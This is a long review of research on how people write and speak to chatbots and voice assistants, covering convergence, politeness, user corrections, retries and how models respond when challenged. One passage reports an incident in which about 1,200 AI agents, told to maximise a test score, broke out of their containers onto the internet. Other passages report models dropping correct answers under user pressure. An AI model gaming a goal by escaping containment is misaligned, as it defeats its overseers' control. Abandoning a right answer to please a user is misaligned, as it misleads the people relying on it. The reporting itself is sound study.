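If a user sends a chatbot 100 replies and 40 contain a negation, the overall probability of a negation is 0.40. If 50 of those replies follow a chatbot message that contains a negation, and 24 of the 50 contain one too, the probability after a chatbot negation is 0.48. The convergence score is the difference, 0.48 − 0.40 = 0.08. A score of zero means that the chatbot's negations made no difference, and a negative score means that the user was less likely than usual to use a negation after the chatbot did.

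The ChatGPT conversations came from WildChat, a collection of about a million logs that users had agreed to share. Blevins compared them with everyday English dialogues and technical support chats between people. The table gives average scores for English. Function words are grammatical words such as pronouns, articles and prepositions.

| Who is replying | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Users, to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
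| ChatGPT, to users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People asking for technical help | 0.022 | 0.104 |
| People giving technical help | 0.020 | 0.103 |

Users' convergence scores are close to those for everyday dialogue between people, though this comparison covers only English. ChatGPT converged on its users about twice as much as they converged on it for function words, and three times as much for nouns. It also converged more than its users did in all eight languages that Blevins studied.

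Users clearly matched ChatGPT more than people matched each other on only one feature, negation. Users scored 0.081, while the scores for human pairs were too close to zero to distinguish from chance. ChatGPT scored 0.213, and Blevins suggests that this may have led users to match it more.

The formula may understate how closely users match ChatGPT's function words, because ChatGPT's messages are long and so usually contain them. If 95 per cent of its messages contain an article, then nearly all of a user's replies follow a message with an article, and the two probabilities cannot differ by more than 0.05. Noun scores may overstate matching, because a reply to a question about a car will usually mention a car, whoever writes it. Blevins tried to include only nouns that have a synonym, such as "car" and "automobile", but some of ChatGPT's high score probably still comes from staying on the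 subject.

The logs also come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced, and users may respond differently to the style of current models. Chen and colleagues (2026), whose work Blevins discusses, analyzed 1,319 English conversations with the later GPT-4o and found that users' pronoun use became more like the model's as a conversation went on. Blevins found no consistent change during a conversation, but the two analyses measured different things. A user who matches ChatGPT to the same small degree in every turn could still end up sounding more like it.

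### Why both findings can hold

Zhang and Yu measured how people write overall, whereas Blevins measured whether people's writing changes in response to the partner's latest message. For example, a customer might use a courtesy such as "thanks" in 60 per cent of all replies to a human agent and in 65 per cent of replies to messages that contained one. With a chatbot, the same customer's figures might be 20 and 25 per cent. The customer would use courtesies three times as often with the person, but the convergence score would be 0.05 with both partners, because the formula subtracts the overall rate from the rate after messages that contained a courtesy.

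The two studies also looked at different features, and articles and prepositions have little to do with courtesy. Dana could stay curt and still start writing "branch" instead of "office" because the chatbot did.

In an earlier study of matching, however, Bhatt and Rios (2021) reported that people accommodate bots differently from how they accommodate other people. Blevins points out that the bots in that study often gave incoherent replies, which would disrupt any conversation. Blevins proposes that matching happens automatically once a program is fluent enough. Courtesy may depend more than matching does on whether people think anyone will mind. Nobody has yet tested this by measuring both matching and courtesy in the same people, with a human or chatbot partner assigned at random.

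### Speaking to voice assistants

People write more carelessly to chatbots than to human agents, but they speak more carefully to voice assistants than to people. Cohn, Barreda and colleagues (2024), in *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech*, recorded 117 adults and children talking to Amazon's Alexa through a smart speaker and to a human experimenter. Alexa and the experimenter followed the same script. Each asked for a sentence and then reported which word it contained. In about one trial in six, they made a staged mistake, such as being unable to tell "bead" from "beat".

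Participants spoke more slowly and at a higher pitch to Alexa than to a person. When either partner misheard them, they slowed down and raised their pitch, but their pitch rose more with Alexa. They spoke more slowly to Alexa even after it had heard them correctly, so they weren't only reacting to mistakes. Earlier studies found that adults also tend to speak more loudly to devices, in German and Swedish as well as English. People make similar changes when they talk over background noise.

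The children, aged 7 to 12, raised their pitch for Alexa more than the adults did. Cohn and colleagues attribute this to the children's experience with speech recognition, which works much worse for children than for adults. In one earlier test, the best system accurately transcribed only 18 per cent of the speech of children aged about five.

Seeing Alexa as a person does not seem to explain how people spoke to it. Participants who said it seemed like a real person generally spoke to it much like those who said it did not. Adults and children also gave a similar range of answers. The likelier explanation is that people expect a device to mishear them. These findings are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of "computers are social actors", in which people apply the same social rules to machines as to each other.

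*A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) reviews research in which people over-articulated their vowels for babies and foreigners, who may have trouble understanding, and raised their pitch for babies but not for foreigners. With pets, they raised their pitch and sounded affectionate but did not over-articulate. People therefore seem to over-articulate to help listeners who might then understand better, while high pitch can be a sign of affection. People also raise their pitch with Alexa, but this looks more like effort than affection, since their pitch rose further when Alexa misheard them.

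One voice assistant user in *Mapping Perceptions of Humanness in Speech-Based Intelligent Personal Assistant Interaction* (2019) tried to "pronounce my words more accurately", though Cohn and colleagues did not measure how precisely people articulated their vowels. Another participant in the 2019 study had learned to phrase questions in a way that got the right information but that nobody would use with a person. Some said they would be more patient with a human's limitations than with an assistant's. *The State of Speech in HCI* (2018), a review, reports that people ask for confirmation and repetition more often, and change the subject less, when talking to computers. A 1993 experiment in the review found that the differences from human conversation shrank as people got used to the computer.

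*What should I say?* (2024) found in a survey that people also report changing their sentence structure more for voice assistants than for AI chat. They had only slight confidence that an assistant would hear them correctly. A typed chatbot can't mishear, and current LLMs usually understand messages with missing words and bad spelling. So in both settings, people may be putting in as much effort as they think the system needs. If so, people should speak more casually to a voice assistant that rarely mishears, but these studies all involve earlier assistants and can't test this.

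### Why people say "please"

Some users are polite to chatbots. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) argues that this politeness has no practical function, because a chatbot has no "face", the public self-image that people protect in conversation. In one of the paper's examples, the user begins with "Great work thank you, great length!" and then asks the chatbot, with a "please", not to move on to later topics.

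Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said that users' courtesies cost the company tens of millions of dollars and called it "money well spent". The paper mentions habit and "futuristic caution", presumably in case a future AI remembers who was polite, as possible motives, but both are guesses. Habit is more plausible, although the failed replication of the politeness experiment is a reason not to assume that everyone is automatically polite to machines.

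People differ a great deal in how courteous they are to a chatbot. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026) analysed 30 typed conversations in which British and American participants followed a recipe with an assistant operated by a hidden person. Sixteen participants were "hyper-efficient" and often typed little more than "next". Six asked many questions and were occasionally courteous. Seven regularly thanked or praised the assistant, and reassured it when it apologised, with replies such as "no worries".

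The remaining participant was "hyper-polite" and the only one who apologised to the assistant. This person thanked it, praised it and hinted at requests instead of making them outright ("I'm ready for the next step"), but never typed "please". Counting that word is therefore a poor way to measure politeness. The word also means different things to different people. Elsweiler and colleagues note that it is routine in British English, whereas Americans often avoid it, especially when one person has power over the other.

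How capable an assistant seems may also affect how people address it. Elsweiler and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to call themselves polite towards more advanced AI, though these self-reports may not match what people do.

### Whether politeness changes the answer

A chatbot without feelings could still respond to politeness, because an LLM generates its reply from the words it receives, including any "please" or insult. The effects on accuracy are small, and their direction varies between experiments. *Mind Your Tone* (2025), by Dobariya and Kumar, reports that impolite prompts led to better answers on multiple-choice questions. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the model was GPT-4o and the advantage was slight.

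*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) suggests the opposite. It compared very rude prompts with neutral or very polite ones on GPT, Gemini and Llama models, and accuracy was lower with the very rude prompts in 27 of 36 comparisons. Many of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. One of the clearer differences was on philosophy questions, where accuracy was about three percentage points lower with very rude prompts than with neutral ones. It was also about two points lower with very polite prompts than with neutral ones.

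The word "polite" covers several things. The polite prompts in *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) range from a plain "Could you please" to one that first expresses admiration for the model's expertise. A model might respond to the flattery, the extra length or the phrasing of the request, and a single comparison of polite with rude prompts can't show which.

Style seems to have a larger effect on how much a chatbot writes. Elsweiler and colleagues ran 18,000 simulated cooking conversations in which LLMs played both cook and assistant. Cooks who sought engagement got replies up to 90 per cent longer than hyper-efficient cooks did, but with only up to 38 per cent more pieces of information, so the information was less dense. The researchers modelled the engagement-seeking cooks on participants who asked many questions, so curiosity may explain more of the difference than courtesy does. Impolite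 messages yielded up to 48 per cent less information per unit of energy than polite ones.

That result complicates the complaint that "please" wastes electricity, as does *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), which found that prompts without politeness led to replies about 14 tokens longer on average. A token is a word or part of a word, and AI companies charge by the token. The extra cost was under two hundredths of a cent per prompt. Other research cited by Elsweiler and colleagues found that polite prompts produce longer replies, so it is unclear whether leaving out "please" would save anything.

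Wording can also affect how well a system identifies what the user wants. Zhang and Yu trained a small LLM on messages to human agents, then tested how well it identified users' intent in messages to chatbots. Adding both terse and formal rewrites to the training messages improved its accuracy by 2.9 per cent. Training on the terse rewrites alone reduced accuracy by 2.6 per cent, even though they resembled the way people write to chatbots. Rewriting the chatbot messages to look more like messages to a person also reduced accuracy, by 1.9 per cent, perhaps because the rewriting lost details. These results support training on many styles, but they give users little reason to polish their prompts.

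### Abuse, and a rule against it

Rudeness to chatbots is rare, at least in the logs. Shao and colleagues report it in 0.9 per cent of conversations, or about 2,250. Nearly half of the conversations contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding or an unsatisfactory answer, so most users who ran into trouble did not become rude.

The figure may still be too low. Before sharing the data, Anthropic removed the conversations that broke its usage policy, fewer than 5 per cent of the total. Insulting Claude did not yet break the policy, but some abusive conversations may have broken other rules. A model also assigned the label, using instructions that the researchers had refined on only ten sample conversations. "Rude" is a broad category that could include both a user who swears at a third wrong answer and one who torments a chatbot for fun.

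Anthropic now draws that distinction in its rules. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), announced in October 2026 and in force since 12 November, addresses abusive behaviour towards its models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reports that the policy prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior", but only in extreme cases where users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". Ordinary frustration, pushback, dark themes in fiction and testing of the models remain acceptable, and a message like Dana's falls well short of what the policy prohibits.

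Sood (2026) reports in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the main penalty is that Claude can end the conversation, and that the rule does not explicitly mention banning users. However, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn users, restrict their access or cut them off for violations generally. The policy applies to people who use Anthropic's own apps, businesses that build products on Claude, and those businesses' customers.

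In the document that sets out how it wants Claude to behave, Anthropic says it is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient (a being whose interests matter morally) but thinks the question is serious enough to justify caution. It does not claim that Claude suffers. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, quotes the passage on moral patients in order to attack it in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026). He published the essay three weeks before Anthropic announced the ban.

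Suleyman states that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer". He argues that consciousness probably depends on biology because it likely evolved to keep organisms alive. He also accuses Anthropic of circular reasoning, since the company trains Claude on a text that calls Claude's moral status uncertain, and Claude is only repeating what it learned when it expresses uncertainty. Comșa makes much the same point but remains agnostic. Suleyman's flat denial is hard to justify because he concedes that the science of consciousness is not settled.

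His main objection is that if developers train a model to think it may have feelings and rights, the model may act as though it were entitled to them, and people may be unable to control it. This objection does not depend on whether AI can suffer. As evidence of the danger, he describes an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents, instructed to maximise a test score, broke out of their containers and onto the internet, and he asks readers to imagine that the agents had also believed they had rights. The incident shows that AI agents can evade control, but he does not report that these agents believed this, so it doesn't show that the belief would make matters worse.

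In an interview after the ban took effect, Suleyman called protecting the welfare of models "very dangerous". Asked whether Microsoft would do anything similar, he answered, "No. Not while I'm around," as TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* reports. But he would consider rights for AI models if he saw evidence that they were conscious, according to Landymore (2026) in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*.

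The objection is mostly about what developers teach a model, so a company could ban users from being cruel to its chatbot without training the chatbot to think it has feelings. The ban and the training are harder to separate at Anthropic, where Claude itself can end an abusive conversation and the training document discusses Claude's welfare.

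## How do people correct a chatbot?

Many chatbots have a thumbs-down button, but users can also object in their next message. Praise, correction and rephrasing in ordinary messages count as implicit feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, distinguish five kinds, which they take from earlier work by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend:

- rephrasing the request to get a better answer
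- saying that the answer is wrong
- saying that it is wrong and how to fix it
- asking for clarification, which here means asking for something the answer left out
- praise

Dana's work on a company history could involve all five. Dana asks for an overview of the offices and gets three paragraphs about their architecture. Dana rephrases the request, typing, "I meant a list of cities with opening years." The new list gives 2016 for Lyon. Dana says that year is wrong, without giving the right one, and the chatbot changes it to 2017. Dana then corrects it, typing, "No, 2018." The corrected list doesn't show which offices have closed, so Dana asks for clarification on which are still open. When the chatbot adds that, Dana types, "Perfect, thanks."

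People also say "I meant" to each other. When a reply shows that the listener has misunderstood, the speaker fixes the original request, which conversation analysts call third-position repair. This carries little social risk because speakers are correcting their own words. "No, 2018" is the kind of outright correction that listeners usually avoid or soften. Saying only that the Lyon year is wrong leaves the fix to the chatbot, much as "2016?" left it to Tom, though the question allowed that Tom might be right.

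Requests for clarification are the hardest kind to classify. Liu and colleagues treat "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as a sign that the first plot fell short, but the user may have thought of the labels only after seeing it.

### How often users give feedback

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. They took 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website where people test models against each other, and 34 from WildChat, where people mostly used ChatGPT for everyday tasks. They later dropped one LMSYS conversation because of a faulty label. Two of the researchers independently labelled about half the conversations. They agreed fairly well on whether a message contained feedback (a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and somewhat less well on the kind of feedback (0.60).

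| User's message | LMSYS messages with feedback | WildChat messages with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

Negative feedback was frequent in later messages, and praise was rare. However, these rates are a poor guide to how often people correct chatbots in general. The LMSYS conversations came from a set that Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already annotated for feedback, so each was bound to contain some.

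Liu and colleagues chose the WildChat conversations at random, but those in their sample tend to be unusually long. Thirty of the 34 include a third message from the user. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025), a master's thesis from Radboud University, covers nearly all of WildChat's first million conversations, and only 26 per cent of those include a third user message. Later messages also come disproportionately from conversations with problems, since a user who is satisfied early has less reason to continue. The 86 WildChat messages in the last row come from at most 29 conversations.

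The paper's tables are also inconsistent. The counts by turn imply that 83 per cent of the messages contained feedback. Two other tables, which report tests of automatic detection on the same conversations, imply about 67 and about 25 per cent.

Automatic detection could in principle give a better estimate by covering far more conversations, but it worked badly here. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini examples of each kind of feedback and asked it to label the messages. It found only 36 per cent of the messages that contained feedback, and 39 per cent of those it flagged contained none. Overall, it labelled 42 per cent of messages correctly, fewer than if it had labelled every message as feedback. Today's models would probably do better.

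Liu and colleagues used this method to collect the thousands of messages they analysed, so their results are also uncertain. Chatbots had refused a request in fewer than 3 per cent of cases, whether or not the user then complained, so refusals do not explain most of the negative feedback. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. The researchers read some of them and found that users tended to praise a model for complying with a request it should have refused, so praise does not always indicate a good answer.

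Users appear to be dissatisfied much less often in *ThoughtTrace* (2026). In its conversations, 57 per cent of user messages extended or built on the previous task, and only 2.9 per cent retried or revised it. Excluding opening requests raises the latter share to just under 4 per cent. Much of the gap between the two studies may come from their definitions. A request to label the y-axis could count as extending the task in *ThoughtTrace*, but Liu and colleagues count it as negative feedback.

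Users also change their minds once they see a result. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) reports that users of a creative AI assistant reformulated their requests more often in its chat than in its gallery of search results (44.4 against 33.1 per cent). Gallery users did so because the results were not relevant, whereas chat users had mostly seen the output and wanted it changed, for example "bluer". Counting every such chat request as a correction would greatly overstate how often the assistant was wrong.

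Counting only corrections would miss errors that users notice and tolerate. In the pilot of *MonitrLLM* (2026), a system for collecting users' own evaluations of LLMs, 61.5 per cent of conversations had at least one follow-up message, ranging from 31 per cent for brainstorming to 80 per cent for coding. One participant sent 16 follow-ups and rated the conversation four out of five, but added in a note that the answers had been wrong about 10 per cent of the time, which nothing in the transcript showed. People also let errors pass when talking to each other, as the 1977 recordings showed, so the lack of a correction is weak evidence that an answer was right.

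### How users word a correction

*The Art of Repair in Human-Agent Conversations* examines 21 real chats from different kinds of work. It finds six things that set off a repair: errors, dissatisfaction, apologies, shortcomings, implicit signals and added context. The parties then classify the trouble, specify it and manage it. Dana, for instance, might classify the trouble as a factual error, specify the Lyon date and manage it by supplying 2018. The paper also distinguishes between incremental, grounding and validating repair processes.

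This taxonomy covers repairs by both chatbots and users, including changes of style and new ways of framing a task. The paper argues that repair is an ordinary part of working with a chatbot, much as it is between people, and not just a response to failure.

Erdal focused on plain factual errors. Erdal collected 24 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 in which a user noticed an error and the trouble lasted several messages, then analysed six of them closely. Users corrected ChatGPT in very different ways, sometimes within one conversation.

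Some corrections were as gentle as those between people. When ChatGPT gave the asteroid Perdix the number 11195, the user asked, "isn't it 8758 not 11195?" By phrasing the correction as a question, the user allowed that they might be mistaken, as did the speaker who asked "Y'mean narrow?" in the 1977 recordings.

Another user wanted a paragraph about a Canadian court case on a patient's right to stop treatment, and ChatGPT repeatedly got the facts wrong. The user bluntly corrected one detail at a time ("no she chose to withdraw care herself"). When that failed, the user pasted in about 175 words of accurate text. Erdal sees this as a practical adjustment to what ChatGPT had been able to do. The user seems to have cared more about getting the paragraph right than about blaming ChatGPT, and typed "thanks" once the paragraph was good enough.

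The user who quoted lines from a hymn was more combative. ChatGPT suggested three wrong titles in a row. The user answered the first two with "thats not the right song" and "thats wrong", and the third by typing the real title in capital letters. Erdal reads the first two replies, which left ChatGPT to find the right answer, as a way of holding it responsible for not knowing better. People sometimes do the same to each other, according to research that Erdal cites. Leaving the other person to make the correction is often considerate, as when a listener asks "Who?", but "thats wrong" asserts an error and withholds the information needed to fix it.

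Users also tested ChatGPT with questions whose answers they already knew. One user opened the web page given as the source of a ChatGPT quotation and could not find the lines. The user then asked for the full passage, received a longer version of the invented quotation, and left without replying. Teachers often test pupils this way, but a colleague might resent it. These tests fit the idea that people correct more openly when they think their partner is not yet competent.

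Other users wanted an explanation. After correcting the number ChatGPT gave for an asteroid, one user asked why it had given the wrong one and added, "did you hallucinate?" When ChatGPT denied it, the user replied politely, "i think you may have hallucinated". The user evidently knew that LLMs make things up, but still asked this one to explain its mistake.

A ChatGPT user looking for laptop software became blunter as the bad links continued. After the first, the user quoted the error message and wrote, "I think that link is wrong". The next message began "It is wrong again", and after a third bad link the user complained, "I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister." Erdal coins "socioinstrument" for something that people treat both as a faulty tool and as a partner who should answer for its faults. This user did both by calling ChatGPT "a robot" and "mister" in the same sentence.

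In the passages Erdal analyses, none of these users apologised for correcting ChatGPT. Some gave reasons, mostly practical ones such as the error message or the facts of the court case. When people correct each other, a reason can also excuse the correction by showing that the speaker isn't just being difficult. These users seem to have given reasons mainly when the information might help ChatGPT find the right answer.

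Student messages in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) include "ur wrong" and "thats still wrong". One student did give a reason, saying that a friend had received 84 out of 100. Another told ChatGPT that the answer was A, that the same question was coming again and that it should not reply until then. These examples come from a category for frustration, so they are probably blunter than most corrections. Such messages were among the strongest signs that a student would stop using ChatGPT. Thanks often came at the end of a successful exchange.

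The transcripts show the range of ways users correct ChatGPT, but not how common each one is. Erdal searched partly for messages that began with words such as "no" or contained words such as "wrong", which favours direct corrections over hints. A second search, for repeated apologies by ChatGPT, found 19 of the 24 conversations and depended less on the user's wording. Both searches looked for persistent errors, so they left out users whose first correction worked and who had less reason to become annoyed. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Erdal expects broken links to be less common now that chatbots can search the web. The comparison with people relies largely on research into speech rather than typing.

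### Misunderstandings and retries

People often have to correct a chatbot because it has misunderstood their request. *When ChatGPT gets it wrong* (2026) examines how people do this in speech. Thirty Korean learners of English, from elementary to upper-intermediate level, did voice role-plays with ChatGPT-4. In more than 12 hours of recordings, the researchers studied the learners' third-position repairs, which are corrections a speaker makes after a reply reveals a misunderstanding. These repairs are harder for learners because, when a reply makes no sense, they may not know whether ChatGPT misheard them, misunderstood a correct sentence or responded to a mistake in their English.

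Doris Dippold, a lecturer at the University of Surrey, analysed simulated conversations in which people booked medical screening appointments by typing to a chatbot. After a misunderstanding, users mostly rephrased their question. According to *Upskilling people to interact with bots helps bridge the digital divide* (2023), the university's account of the research, this worked only about half the time. Using the bot's own wording worked more than 60 per cent of the time, and restating the original purpose worked every time.

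Suppose the bot fails to understand "Can I have the scan on Tuesday?" A user might rephrase the question as "Is Tuesday free?" or restate the purpose with "I want to book a screening appointment." Rephrasing suits a listener who has followed the conversation but missed the last question. A receptionist, for example, would already know the purpose, and repeating it halfway through the call might sound impatient. The bot has to recognise which task the user wants, and restating the purpose gives it that information.

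Users seldom restated their purpose, so the perfect success rate for doing so may come from only a few attempts. They also chose which repair to use, and may have restated their purpose in cases that were easier to resolve. The study predates the spread of LLM chatbots, which understand rephrased questions much better. Its advice may matter less now, except with simple booking and customer service bots.

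Some users try again without giving the chatbot any new information. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classifies two examples as retries without feedback. In one, a user asked for prompts for designing phone wallpaper, then sent almost the same message with the word "Best" added. In the other, a user asked for 20 ideas for summer camp themes, then for 20 more creative ones, then 20 more. The first user seems dissatisfied, but the second may have liked the ideas and wanted more.

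People also give up. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) recorded older adults using Amazon's Alexa at home for a month. They did not try again after 108 of the 346 errors. In the other 238 cases, the first retry solved the problem 107 times, the user gave up 43 times, and the user kept retrying 88 times. The most common reaction was to say "no", once or repeatedly. Participants also interrupted Alexa 21 times, whereas listeners rarely interrupt a person to correct them. But Alexa can continue a mistaken reply for some time, and it does not adjust to a puzzled look as a person might.

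### Regenerating, editing and starting afresh

Chatbots also allow repairs that are impossible between people. Users can press a button to get another answer to the same message, edit an earlier message and continue from there, or start a new conversation. A person who was asked the same question twice would remember their first answer and might wonder what was wrong with it.

These options matter because the model usually receives the whole conversation again with each new message, including any errors and the messages correcting them. Barry and Hines (2026), in *Mutable Transcripts*, call the build-up of outdated material "context pollution" and warn that it can affect later answers. Something like this may have happened with the court case. ChatGPT wrongly wrote that the patient's parents opposed her decision, and it repeated the claim even after the user had supplied the facts. The user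 finally told it to leave the family out.

Editing the original message avoids the problem, because the conversation continues from the new version. ChatGPT and Claude let users edit any earlier message of theirs, which creates a separate branch of the conversation. Gemini and Duck.ai let them edit only their latest message.

Barry and Hines had 17 people try a prototype that rewrites the whole conversation on request. For example, a user who had asked about a country's economy in 2021 could change the year to 2022, and the prototype would update every later answer. Participants found the rewritten conversations clearer than ordinary chats and were less inclined to start again. But the researchers designed the tasks around the problems their prototype solves, and 15 of the 17 participants worked in technology, so other users might find the prototype harder to use.

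People who use chatbots to write fiction often start over in a new conversation. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) linked each of 275,635 story requests from a later, larger version of WildChat to the earlier request it most resembled. In 94.2 per cent of the linked pairs, the earlier request was in a different conversation. Users typically changed the plot, a character or the wording and sent the whole request again.

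Deshmukh and colleagues deliberately left out short follow-ups such as "make it about a cat", which users send within a conversation, so the 94 per cent figure does not show how often writers start a new conversation to make a change. Many writers were also exploring alternatives rather than fixing mistakes. In one example, a writer asked for a story about characters from *Dragon Ball Z* and then for one about characters from *Gilmore Girls*, which does not suggest that the first story was bad.

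There is little good data on how often people regenerate answers. Companies can track it with a "retry rate", which *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) defines as the share of a chatbot's replies that users regenerate at least once. Outside researchers often lose this information when they prepare conversations for analysis. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) explains that ChatGPT exports a conversation as a tree that branches wherever the user regenerates an answer or edits a message. The researchers kept only one branch to get a single readable conversation. Regenerating an answer also doesn't show what was wrong with it, so it is less useful than a written correction for improving the model.

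*Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise* (2024) studied people refining prompts for business tasks and found that 11 per cent of edits undid or redid an earlier one. The share was 40 per cent for edits to instructions about what the model should do when it did not have the answer, compared with 8 or 9 per cent for edits to the task description. The researchers suggest that users may forget what they have already tried or be unsure which changes will improve the output.

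Starting a new conversation can clear out errors, but it also loses any corrections that worked. The user with the court case appears to have done this after two bad paragraphs, since a conversation with the same request began from the same internet address 29 seconds later. The new conversation also went wrong, and the user had to supply the facts. Eleven hours later, the user returned to it and asked for more writing on the case, without having to explain the case again.

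## What does a chatbot do when it is corrected?

When Dana asked for an overview of the offices, the chatbot guessed what Dana meant instead of asking whether Dana wanted their history or just a list. Dana had to read three paragraphs about architecture to find out that the guess was wrong. A human listener can catch a misunderstanding early by asking "Huh?" or "Which offices?" Chatbots seldom ask, so a misunderstanding usually goes unnoticed unless the user spots it in the answer.

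### How often chatbots ask

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, used a model to label messages from WildChat and Bing Chat logs. The chatbots asked for clarification in 2 per cent of their messages, while users sought or offered clarification in 6 per cent of theirs. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18 per cent of their messages and reworded an earlier request in 5 per cent.

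When the paper's abstract says that LLMs are three times less likely than humans to clarify, it is comparing chatbots with their own users, who have a different job in the conversation. In the paper's dialogues where a person played the assistant, the human assistants, like the chatbots, asked for clarification in 2 per cent of messages. They may have had less to clarify, since their users made corrections in only 3 per cent of messages. A clearer difference is that the chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 per cent of their messages, against 5 per cent for the human assistants. A long answer can cover several readings of a request, but the user then has to find the part that fits.

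In an earlier experiment, reported in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took conversations led by teachers, emotional supporters and fundraisers, and had GPT-3.5 write its own version of each of their messages. Its versions were 77.5 per cent less likely than the originals to ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question or acknowledge what the other person had said. When one student explained that leading the class was like being a president or mayor, the teacher checked, "Oh, like a head girl?", whereas GPT-3.5 congratulated the student.

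Later models still tend to answer ambiguous questions without first asking what the user means. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models, the newest of them GPT-4.1, on questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each of three films. Most of the models said such questions were ambiguous at least 60 per cent of the time when asked directly, but no model asked for clarification in more than about 5 per cent of cases when given only the question. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so they were worse at recognising ambiguity than the 60 per cent figure suggests.

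*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found the same habit in GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A simulated user asked an ambiguous question with one intended meaning and corrected any wrong guess. The researchers then tested GPT-5.4 with an instruction to ask for clarification whenever a question was ambiguous, and with longer instructions based on mistakes in earlier conversations. The table gives averages per conversation for factual questions.

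| GPT-5.4's instructions | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Length in turns | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about ambiguity | 0.81 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 63% |
| Ask if ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 4.2 | 60% |
| Longer instructions | 0.68 | 0.15 | 2.1 | 65% |

An instruction to ask questions reduced the model's wrong assumptions by about two thirds, but its questions then kept repeating earlier ones or requesting information the user had already given. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), nearly all the models generated fewer questions than a programming task required, and longer reasoning improved their code but did not increase the number of questions.

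Some products, including OpenAI's deep research tool, now ask questions before starting work. For ordinary requests, the model guesses what the user wants and the user checks the guess, much as in 2023.

### Solvable and unsolvable problems

In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) tested both parts of conversational repair, examining whether models notice trouble themselves and what they do when a user objects. They gave five models 2,511 maths problems that had an answer and 2,600 that did not. In one of the unsolvable problems, Faye arranges her pencils and crayons in 16 rows with minus six crayons in each, a number that a good listener would query.

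Whatever the model answered, the researchers then challenged it in three separate versions of the conversation:

- "Are you sure?"
- "Are you sure that [the model's answer] is correct?"
- "Shouldn't it be 36?"

They chose 36 because it was not the answer to any of the solvable problems, so the third challenge always points to a wrong number. Whether the first two challenges are justified depends on the model's answer. The ranges in the table cover all three challenges.

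| Model | Unsolvable problems it declined to solve | Right answers kept (solvable) | Wrong answers put right (solvable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 99% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 45% | 97–100% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 98% | 12–24% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 63–92% | up to 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller version) | 18% | 57–69% | 62–70% |

Every model gave a number for more than half of the unsolvable problems. The share of these responses that mentioned something wrong with the question ranged from 42 per cent for Phi-4 to 70 per cent for Claude, according to a rough automatic classifier. A user who reads the working may therefore see a warning that is missing from the final answer.

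GPT-4o rarely changed its answers when challenged, so it kept most of its wrong answers as well as its right ones. DeepSeek corrected about two thirds of its wrong answers, but it had few to correct. Out of 1,000 solvable problems, it would get about 950 right at first. If then asked only "Are you sure?", it would abandon roughly 410 of those correct answers and fix about 30 of the other 50. Claude looks like the best compromise on solvable problems, but its correction rate is based on only about 50 wrong answers.

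Claude was much easier to mislead when a problem had no answer. It answered 36 to 1,127 of the 2,600 unsolvable problems after the challenge "Shouldn't it be 36?", about 200 times as often as after the other two challenges. GPT-4o was no more likely to answer 36 when the researchers suggested it. Mistral adopted the suggestion on both solvable and unsolvable problems.

Newer models have since overtaken all five, and school maths is an unusually clear-cut subject. The individual profiles will not last, but they show that little of what a user learns from correcting one chatbot applies to another. Someone used to GPT-4o would learn that objecting is pointless, while someone used to DeepSeek who didn't check the results would conclude that objecting nearly always helps.

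### What a changed answer tells the user

The researchers knew the right answers, but people often ask "Are you sure?" because they don't know them. Suppose Dana doesn't know when the Porto office opened, and the chatbot says 2011. Dana types, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The chatbot apologises and says 2012. It may have corrected a mistake, dropped a right answer under pressure or swapped one wrong year for another, and the reply would read the same in all three cases.

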